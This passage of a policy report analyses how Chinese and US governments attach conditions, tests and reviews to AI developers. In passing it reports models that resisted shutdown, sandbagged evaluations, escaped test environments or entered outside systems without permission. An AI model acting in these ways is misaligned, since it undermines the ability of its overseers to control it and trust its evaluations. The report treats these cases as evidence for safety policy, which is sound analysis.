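Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test when the model refuses to answer. The first contains questions it should refuse, and the second contains questions it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and beliefs, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

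The 31 risks do not include a model helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or evading human control. A question about bomb-making could fall under terrorism or harm to health. But single questions test what a model is willing to say and reveal little about what it can do as an agent over many steps.

A 90 per cent pass mark is also much too low for dangerous knowledge. If a model gives a usable answer to one dangerous request in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one usable answer.

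An earlier version, a technical document from February 2024, came slightly closer to frontier safety. It told developers to watch for long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help create malware and biological or chemical weapons, but gave no tests for these abilities. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* points out that the May 2024 draft of the national standard dropped this passage. The draft also did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving forbidden answers.

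Companies run these tests themselves, and several, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped draft the standard. Their involvement does not seem to have made the political tests lenient. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial officials often demand more than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. NetEase profits when clients are cautious, but officials also run their own tests, so companies have good reason to take its advice seriously.

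The process also leaves a gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers AI through an interactive or programmable interface. A company that only publishes weights does not clearly fit this definition, even though people who download the weights can remove the model's safeguards.

### Vouchers, funds and public customers

Much of China's direct support comes from cities. Many give small companies computing vouchers, which pay part of the cost of renting chips in a data centre. PYMNTS's *China Offers 'Computing Vouchers' to Small AI Startups* reported that at least 17 cities had promised them. Tom's Hardware's *China provides 'computing vouchers' for AI startups to train large language models* reported that vouchers for start-ups were worth $140,000 to $280,000. In July 2026, according to the Beijing municipal government,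 an industrial zone in the capital called Beijing E-Town began paying up to 65 per cent of what local companies spend on using AI models.

These sums matter to a small company but very little to a frontier developer. At the prices in South Korea's contest, the largest start-up voucher would cover less than two days' rental of 1,000 advanced chips.

The national government provides larger support. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The industry ministry has also invited companies and research institutes to apply for support to develop 22 computing technologies, as part of its *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign*.

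Some of this support has conditions. E-Town's vouchers are for companies legally operating in the zone. In 2024 Beijing's city government planned to subsidize companies that bought Chinese-made chips, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. Published descriptions of the schemes mention a company's size, location and whose chips it buys, but not how it tests or secures its models.

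A single city would find it hard to attach a safety condition to its subsidies. Cities compete to attract AI developers, so a company that disliked the condition could move to another city and collect a subsidy there. The national government could avoid this by setting the same condition everywhere, as the CAC does for filing.

The state is also a large customer, and it has acted on security concerns in that role. Early in 2026, many technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies over data security concerns. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Whether the state uses a product can therefore depend on how safe it seems, but in this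 case officials were reacting to one product's faults and did not offer developers contracts in return for better testing.

### Frontier safety in official documents

Official documents now cover AI risks well beyond those from content. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published three versions of a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first, from September 2024, it said it could not rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In the second, a year later, it added the principle of preventing loss of control and expanded its treatment of catastrophic risks.

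TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during evaluations or broke out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control, and calls for research towards shared rules on catastrophic risks. It makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", but also says that development and safety should have equal weight.

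China has developed emergency plans for AI alongside the framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. In September, TC260 published a guide that sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and sets out what companies should do before, during and after an incident.

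Concordia AI, an organisation that studies and promotes AI safety in China, reports in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks. Concordia also found that an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which mentioned AI risks for the first time, created no new binding duties for developers.

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and call for users to keep the final say over its decisions. In July, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

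Officials' daily work has changed less. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's main AI conference that July, found that regulators still focused mainly on information security and political content. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

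The state has some capacity to test for dangerous abilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for security risks in writing code and rated two of them high-risk. In February 2026, CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. A developer loses very little from a bad result if customers and other agencies cannot tell which model it belongs to.

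### What developers have published

In a frontier safety policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, it might promise to secure a model's weights more tightly once the model can give real help with biological weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.AI), MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish such policies. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three had done so. Five of the other 17 signatories had also broken the promise.

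Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed domestic commitments in December 2024 to test their models before release and throughout their use. A July 2025 version also covered misuse in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed it, but DeepSeek did not take part, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results. In a Concordia survey, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

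The most complete Chinese policy is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain. The laboratory offered the framework as an example for other developers, which don't have to follow it.

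Chinese AI developers showed signs of doing more on safety in autumn 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on using Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. The need for such measures was also growing. In August, Concordia reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold, and that same month Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

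The Asia Society found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal requirement rather than a research priority of their own. Several people it spoke to blamed American chip controls for leaving developers with fewer resources for testing. That may be partly true, but writing and publishing a safety policy takes very little computing power.

If companies do what the law requires, new legal requirements should change their behavior. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and maintain a frontier safety policy. The filing system would make this fairly easy to enforce, because officials already get access to models before launch and can delay their release. Detecting these risks would be harder, because people trained to spot forbidden political answers cannot judge whether a model helps a virologist. The CAC would need specialists.

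### Does the regulator need to be independent?

Critics of Chinese regulation doubt that any agency could stop a company that the leadership wants to succeed. Angela Zhang points out that the Chinese state makes AI policy and also invests in, supplies, buys from and regulates the industry. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes an analyst who calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's aim of using AI for national strength severely constrains individual companies and scientists. Local officials have their own reasons to be lenient, because a successful developer brings their city investment and prestige.

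A counterargument is that Chinese regulators do not need independence to enforce what the leadership cares about. The Cyberspace Administration of China delays chatbots from the country's biggest technology companies because of how they answer political questions. In November 2020, regulators halted the payments company Ant Group's share offering two days before trading was due to begin. After the central government tightened the rules on its scrubber premium in 2007, power plants in Jiangsu soon ran their scrubbers almost all the time. Johnson expected developmental states to be similarly effective once they adopt solving a problem as a goal.

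This reply is convincing about punishment, since China can impose a high w on almost any company when its leaders want to. It is weaker on detection. An official can read a model's answer to a political question or check a plant's limestone receipts, but has no equally simple way to check whether a model will stay under control. Many agencies also share responsibility for AI, so it may be unclear which one is responsible for a new priority.

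A regulator's independence from the leadership would matter most when safety conflicted with China's effort to lead in AI. Political censorship slows developers and costs them money, but the Party wants it for its own sake. Delaying China's best model for six months because of an uncertain test result would be a much harder decision, and a regulator that takes its priorities from the leadership could not make it alone. The OpenClaw restrictions don't show whether China would accept such a delay, because they applied to the state's own offices and companies and did not delay a leading Chinese model.

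### Licences to export AI

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export restricted technologies. They had to register certain transfers from the day the draft appeared, while public consultation ran until 15 November.

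The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreign customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason for the controls, including the use of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. Technology that a company has already published would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

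An export licence mainly determines who receives a technology, and the published accounts of the draft do not mention safety tests for the developer. The ministry could add them by asking for test results before granting a licence. Chinese developers are expanding abroad quickly, so a licence would be worth far more to them than a city's computing voucher. The tests would have to come before the developer published a model's weights.

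## US chip subsidies and federal data centre sites, 2022 to 2025: conditions written and removed

A condition set by the US government may fall due under a different administration, whereas in China the same party will still be in power. President Joe Biden's administration attached long lists of terms to subsidies for chip factories and then to the use of federal land for AI data centres. Donald Trump took office in January 2025. By the end of August his administration had released the chipmaker Intel from most of its terms and revoked Biden's data centre order, which would have required developers on federal land to let officials evaluate their models.

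### What chipmakers had to promise

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for companies that built or expanded chip factories in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies by January 2025.

Congress wrote some of the conditions itself. According to *CHIPS Incentives Program*, NIST's notice inviting applications, a company needed an offer of state or local support, commitments to train workers and invest in the community, and a workable plan to run the factory without more federal grants. It also had to show that the money would lead to investment that would not otherwise happen, which would rule out Wade's small followership. Deseret News reported that for ten years a recipient could not make new semiconductor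 investments in "countries of concern", which include China.

The Commerce Department added terms in February 2023. A company that received more than $150 million had to share with the government part of any cash flow far above its own forecasts, up to 75 per cent of the grant. A company asking for that much also had to explain how its workers would get affordable childcare. The CHRO Association, an employers' group, pointed out that Biden had dropped a $276 billion national childcare plan in 2021 because it lacked support in the Senate. The subsidy therefore looked like a way to make companies provide what Congress had refused to fund.

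The department negotiated milestones with each recipient and reimbursed the company's costs as it met them. This makes d and w in the compliance inequality high, because officials check progress before they pay and, by default, do not pay a company that falls behind.

The Act also created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. Companies could claim it without negotiating milestones or childcare. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion was 12.8 per cent of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas. If all of that spending qualified, even the original credit would be worth $9.25 billion, almost twice the grant. A company that disliked the department's terms could give up the grant and keep the larger subsidy, so V was smaller than the headline figures suggest.

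### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

In November 2024 Intel won a grant of about $7.9 billion, the largest in the programme. By August 2025 it had received only $2.2 billion. It had postponed the opening of its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031, and it lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025. ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) reported doubts that Intel could keep meeting the terms of its funding without help.

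The milestones had protected public money, since the department had paid only for work that Intel had done. But they could not make Intel finish a factory that had too few customers to fill it. An advanced factory costs far more than the grant, so without those customers C had risen above V in the inequality.

On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to pay Intel $8.9 billion for 433 million shares, or about 9.9 per cent of the company, at roughly $20.47 each. It had already promised Intel this money, with $5.7 billion left from the grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to supply the military with advanced chips. Some people have since proposed similar state shareholdings in AI developers.

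Five days later Intel and the Commerce Department amended the grant contract. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the securities regulator, lists the changes.

| Condition | Source | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on expanding chip production in certain countries** | CHIPS Act | Kept |
| **Limits on research and licensing with certain foreign entities** | CHIPS Act | Kept |
| **No spending the grant on dividends or share buybacks** | CHIPS Act | Kept |
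| **Workforce policies** | CHIPS Act and Commerce Department | Dropped except where the law requires them |
| **Payment by milestone** | Grant contract | Dropped |
| **Sharing of high cash flows** | Commerce Department and grant contract | Dropped |

The department also kept a restriction on selling control of Intel to certain foreign buyers. If Intel breaks any of the remaining conditions, it may have to repay some or all of the money. Notebookcheck reported that officials would drop other repayment terms on money they had already paid.

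Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible projects, so the public had received investment about equal to the grant. But the last $5.7 billion of the grant no longer depended on Intel completing any further work.

The shares partly replaced the profit-sharing term, since the public gains if Intel recovers. But the shares gave officials little say in how Intel is run, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors in most cases.

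The government did gain one new means of influence. For five years, if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip manufacturing business, the government can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale. If Intel's shares were trading at $40, the government would gain roughly $4.8 billion, largely at the expense of other shareholders. At $20 or less it would gain nothing, so there would be no penalty if Intel were struggling and had most reason to sell.

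American officials wanted a domestic maker of advanced chips, and withholding the grant would have hurt the company they were trying to save. South Korea's government rescued its largest chaebol in the 1980s for similar reasons.

### Executive Order 14141

Six days before he left office, Biden signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites where companies could build data centres large enough to train frontier models. The data centres were meant to be running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

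A company would pay all the costs, including market rent. It would mainly save time, because officials would speed up its permits and help it connect to the grid. V could still be large for a developer that was short of electricity, but a developer with a good private site had little to gain.

In return, the companies had to follow official standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which would protect model weights as well as buildings and equipment. Companies that owned or operated the data centres also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess whether models posed national security or other significant risks. The agreement covered any model that a company trained, ran or stored at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and then running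 or storing it there. Companies also had to help the government regularly assess the national security implications of models developed at the site.

These duties gave officials access but little control. The order set no pass mark, did not require evaluation before release, and did not oblige a developer to fix or hold back a model that did badly. The two departments could have added such terms to the leases. They could also have left out the duties altogether, because the order required them to include the duties only as far as doing so was consistent with their legal powers and with national defence, national security or the public interest.

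Bulfone and colleagues would probably call the evaluation agreement a soft-coded condition. It would have raised d but left each administration to decide w.

The order also covered more than security and testing. Companies had to buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. They had to plan to offer spare compute to small firms, and either buy some American-made chips or plan to make them usable in their data centres. When choosing among applicants, officials would consider wages, apprenticeships and the effect on local communities.

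### Federal sites under Trump

Trump left the order in force for six months, but his officials began planning without its safety terms. In April 2025 the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) asked companies about 16 possible sites. The department kept the aim of opening data centres by the end of 2027, but the lease terms it suggested dealt with who would bear the costs and liabilities.

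On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order with a new one, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order directed officials to offer federal land and financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. Projects could qualify if they cost at least $500 million or added more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. The order did not require firms to let officials evaluate models.

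The Energy Department then invited bids for four sites. For Oak Ridge in Tennessee, its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) required tenants to pay for utilities, restore the land afterwards and post a bond to cover demolition. Officials could enter the property at reasonable times and end the lease on grounds to be defined in it. The department also restricted the involvement of certain foreign entities, and MeriTalk reported that bidders had to show they complied with cybersecurity rules. Some protection against theft and foreign influence therefore outlasted Biden's order.

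By August 2026 the department had turned down the Oak Ridge proposals, at least for the time being. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department wanted to focus on leases at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. At Savannah River, South Carolina, officials had chosen a company for lease negotiations only that July, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

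The Paducah project shows that the administration cares about conditions on energy supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a privately funded campus costing more than $100 billion. Its partners plan to build more generation and storage than the campus needs, in line with Trump's pledge to protect households from higher electricity bills. The announcement does not mention securing model weights or evaluating models.

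The investment company Brookfield will develop and operate the Paducah data centres. If an AI developer rents space from Brookfield, the conditions in Brookfield's lease will not automatically bind the developer. The Oak Ridge terms forbid subleases without the department's written approval. With the same clause at Paducah, officials could require testing before they let a developer move in. The administration resumed reviewing frontier models in 2026 under Executive Order 14409, but by request and not through leases.

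### Why the conditions did not last

One explanation is that Biden's officials asked for too much. Schmitz's warning about excessive conditions fits this view, because a long list of conditions slows projects down, which gives the next government a good reason to scrap the list.

The chip programme was slow. More than two years passed between the Act and the first final award in September 2024. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC both postponed factories while they waited, and TSMC cited uncertainty about the federal money. One applicant said getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". Congress later exempted some projects from federal environmental review, so it evidently thought at least one requirement was a burden.

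There is less evidence against the social conditions. The Congressional Research Service looked at the main reasons companies gave for delays, which were late funding, a shortage of skilled workers, customer demand and planning for environmental effects. Childcare and profit sharing were not among them. TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory because it could not find enough people to install the equipment, and it settled a dispute with local unions partly by supporting a training programme. Some workforce commitments may therefore have helped projects progress.

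That evidence is limited, because a company negotiating for billions of dollars has good reason not to criticise the terms in public. The number of terms may also have delayed the funding.

The federal sites provide a better test because the conditions were removed before anyone had built anything there. Biden's order aimed for full operation by the end of 2027. Its rules on clean power, labour and model evaluation are gone, but the Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031. Biden's date was only a target and might also have slipped. Still, removing the conditions did not make the sites quick to build, since power plants and grid connections take years under any president.

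The other explanation is that the conditions depended on the executive branch, so a new president could remove them. Intel's amendment supports this. Officials dropped the childcare plan, but also the milestones and the public's share of high profits, which were central to the bargain. They kept mainly what the CHIPS Act required. If the main problem had been that the contract carried too many conditions, they could have dropped the childcare plan and kept the other two. No statute required the evaluations in Biden's data centre order, so Trump could end them by executive order.

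Contractual conditions were not enough either. Intel's contract included milestones, but both Intel and the government wanted to change it. A contract lets each party hold the other to its terms, so it offers the public no protection when both agree to weaken them.

Contracts protected the companies' money much better. In March 2025 Trump urged Congress to get rid of the CHIPS Act, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, later suggested that grants should cover 4 per cent or less of a project's cost. Yet by July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cancelled or reduced. TSMC's and Micron's grants fell below 4 per cent of project costs because the companies promised to invest more, and Micron's grant rose by $275 million.

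The complaint about overloading is more convincing for the data centre order than for the chip grants. Biden had put model evaluation in the same order as clean-power rules that Trump's administration was unlikely to keep, and Trump revoked the whole order. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute under a new name, so it did not object to all government testing. A shorter order on security and evaluation might have survived, although the Energy Department's plans in April 2025 suggest that officials had little interest in such conditions.

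A safety condition would probably last longest if Congress put it in a statute. Statutes change slowly and AI tests go out of date quickly, so Congress could write the duty to admit testers into law and let an agency choose the tests. A later administration could still decline to enforce that duty, as Indian officials did with unused licences. Congress could make this harder by having support stop automatically unless the testing body confirms it has evaluated each new model.

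## The United States in 2026: reviewing frontier models by request

In June 2026 the Trump administration began asking AI developers to let officials test new models, which Biden's data centre order would have required of companies on federal land. No statute, lease or grant backed the request, and Executive Order 14409, which made it, stated that it created no licensing power. Yet by the end of the month the government had made Anthropic suspend access to one model, and OpenAI had limited the release of another under official pressure. Developers probably went along mainly because the government could hurt them through contracts, export controls and security powers. Officials mostly wanted early access and a say in who could use a model first, and they asked for much less on how developers make their models safe.

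### What the order asks for

Trump almost signed an earlier version of the order. On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon, then called it off. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that a few last-minute calls were enough to stop the draft even though it claimed no mandatory authority. The law firm Jones Walker names David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as the caller. Trump said the next morning that the order "gets in the way" when America was leading China.

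On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order that reduced the requested early access to new models from up to 90 days in the draft to up to 30. Objections from Silicon Valley had apparently lowered C, the cost of complying, before the scheme began.

The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a secret way of measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. The developer and officials together choose these partners, which would include companies that run critical infrastructure.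 Those companies could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals have a comparable tool.

Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so nobody can sue under it because a developer was wrongly designated or because officials overlooked a dangerous model.

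The review covers only a small part of safety practice. Its threshold depends on cyber skill alone, so the review would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order sets no pass mark and does not call for a developer to fix a problem or delay a release after a bad result.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, officials define covered models narrowly, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety (making models behave as people want) to AI security (protecting systems from attack).

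The order still gave the government an official test of when a model has become dangerous, which it had lacked. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable mandatory system would need such a test, and that the test is a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order on AI.

### Restrictions in June and July

Officials began restricting models before they had finished the framework. Within two weeks of the order, the government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". The Congressional Research Service, probably referring to the same episode, writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company that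 can't check its users' citizenship has to shut out almost everyone to obey a ban on foreigners.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this decision to pressure from the administration.

In July, CNBC reported that officials were now choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, Anthropic had chosen who got its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that both companies' partner lists now need government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

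| | **Text of the order** | **Reported practice** |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of early users** | Developers and officials choose together | Officials approve the lists |
| **Public release** | No power to license or permit | One model suspended, another limited to vetted users |
| **Timing** | Framework due by 1 August | Restrictions from June |

The evidence for the June restrictions is strong, since OpenAI confirmed its own and the Congressional Research Service described Anthropic's. CNBC's account of the partner lists relied on two unnamed people. But the White House's reply does not really contradict that account, because a developer might join voluntarily and then find that officials can veto its customers.

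These restrictions delayed the models but did not keep such technology off the market for long. By November both companies were selling newer models to the public.

### The unpublished framework

The administration completed the framework on 1 August, on time. A White House official confirmed this two days later but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials met leading technology companies to discuss it.

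The White House plan that week was to exempt lower-cost "open" models from vetting (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The exemption would spare some small developers a review, but it fits the purpose of the review badly, because cost is a poor guide to how well a model can attack a computer network, and a release of open weights is permanent.

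The framework was still secret on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) could not establish which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

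More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A large developer that knows the rules can plan its training and release dates around them, while a smaller one may not know whether it is exempt. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article by hightechir, notes that a company must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered.

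Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn what the government fears most. But that does not justify hiding the rules on coverage, deadlines or the choice of partners. India's licensing system favoured business houses that knew how to work with officials, and unpublished rules could likewise favour the largest AI developers.

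The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a middle course. It objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. Research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which the government funds and outside organisations run, would assess the standards under the usual secrecy rules. NIST, the federal standards institute, would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers, which makes them more independent of industry. But they depend on defence contracts, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so they might find it awkward to tell their sponsor it was wrong.

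### Why developers comply

Like MITI's guidance in Japan, an American official's request carries weight because the government controls other things the company needs, most obviously contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. A developer on bad terms with the administration could lose this business to a rival.

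The government can also stop sales, as it showed with Fable. A ban on foreign users works much like an export control. Control over the partner lists also gives officials influence, because banks and utilities that get a model early may become its long-term customers.

Companies probably have motives besides fear. The NSA knows things about cyberattacks that developers do not, and a company may prefer to hear about a dangerous ability before criminals discover it. A company that took part in a review could also cite the review if something later went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the government's testing centre more money.

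A request can work without legal force, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a new model earns its developer $10 million a day in profit. Joining the review delays its release by ten days, which costs $100 million. If the developer refuses, officials may use some other power to suspend the model for sixty days, which would cost $600 million. Joining has the lower expected cost if the chance of a suspension is above one in six. Officials always notice a refusal, so d in the compliance inequality is 1, and only w, the chance that they act on it, is uncertain. After the Fable ban, no developer could safely assume that w was zero.

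The threat gives a developer a good reason to submit its model for review, but a weaker one to make the model safer. Stronger safeguards might persuade officials to allow a release, but the developer has to know which safeguards they would accept. If it doesn't, it may gain more by spending money on lobbying than on safeguards.

A developer could also go to court. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit without existing statutory authority or a new law, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. Court action would therefore protect a company against a formal permit system, but it would help less against a request, because a company can see that its next contract is at risk even if nobody refuses it a permit. A lawsuit can also take longer than the period in which a model is worth selling.

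### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government used its security powers against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Officials refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. This designation can exclude a company's products from defence contracts, including from work done by other suppliers.

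Anthropic challenged the decision, and two courts ruled differently. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

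The government's argument has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander needs to know that a supplier cannot change a system during an operation. But if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could have bought from another company. A designation goes further because it can also make the company lose customers who did not object to its restrictions.

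Developers limit harm from their models partly by restricting how they are used, and in this case the state used its leverage to weaken those restrictions. Conditional support advances whatever goals the current government has, so officials who want fewer limits can use it to make developers less careful. Other companies now have to guess whether officials will punish them for a dangerous model or for refusing an order. The breakup of South Korea's Kukje group left other chaebol with similar doubts.

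The case also suggests the leverage has limits. Anthropic went to court rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. By then it was a large company with many private customers, so V, the value of what the Pentagon could take away, was only part of its business.

### The September accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at the White House to sign a safety accord with Trump. Leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed too. The two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

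1. Staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They look for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

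This is much closer to a full account of safety practice than the cyber tests in the June order. It also responds to four cases Anthropic had reported in which its models got into outside systems without permission, and to OpenAI's and Meta's disclosures of their own testing incidents.

Bulfone and colleagues would probably call these soft-coded terms. They resemble the American rules for large listed companies' accounts since 2002, which also require internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But under those rules, an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a public board inspects the auditors.

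The accord has no such penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His administration has not explained how it will check what they do. Formally, both d and w are close to zero.

Existing law might still penalize companies that break their promises. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, reports that the administration's AI task force is focusing on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is on the task force, can act against companies that deceive consumers. It could argue that a company deceived consumers by promising outside audits and never holding them.

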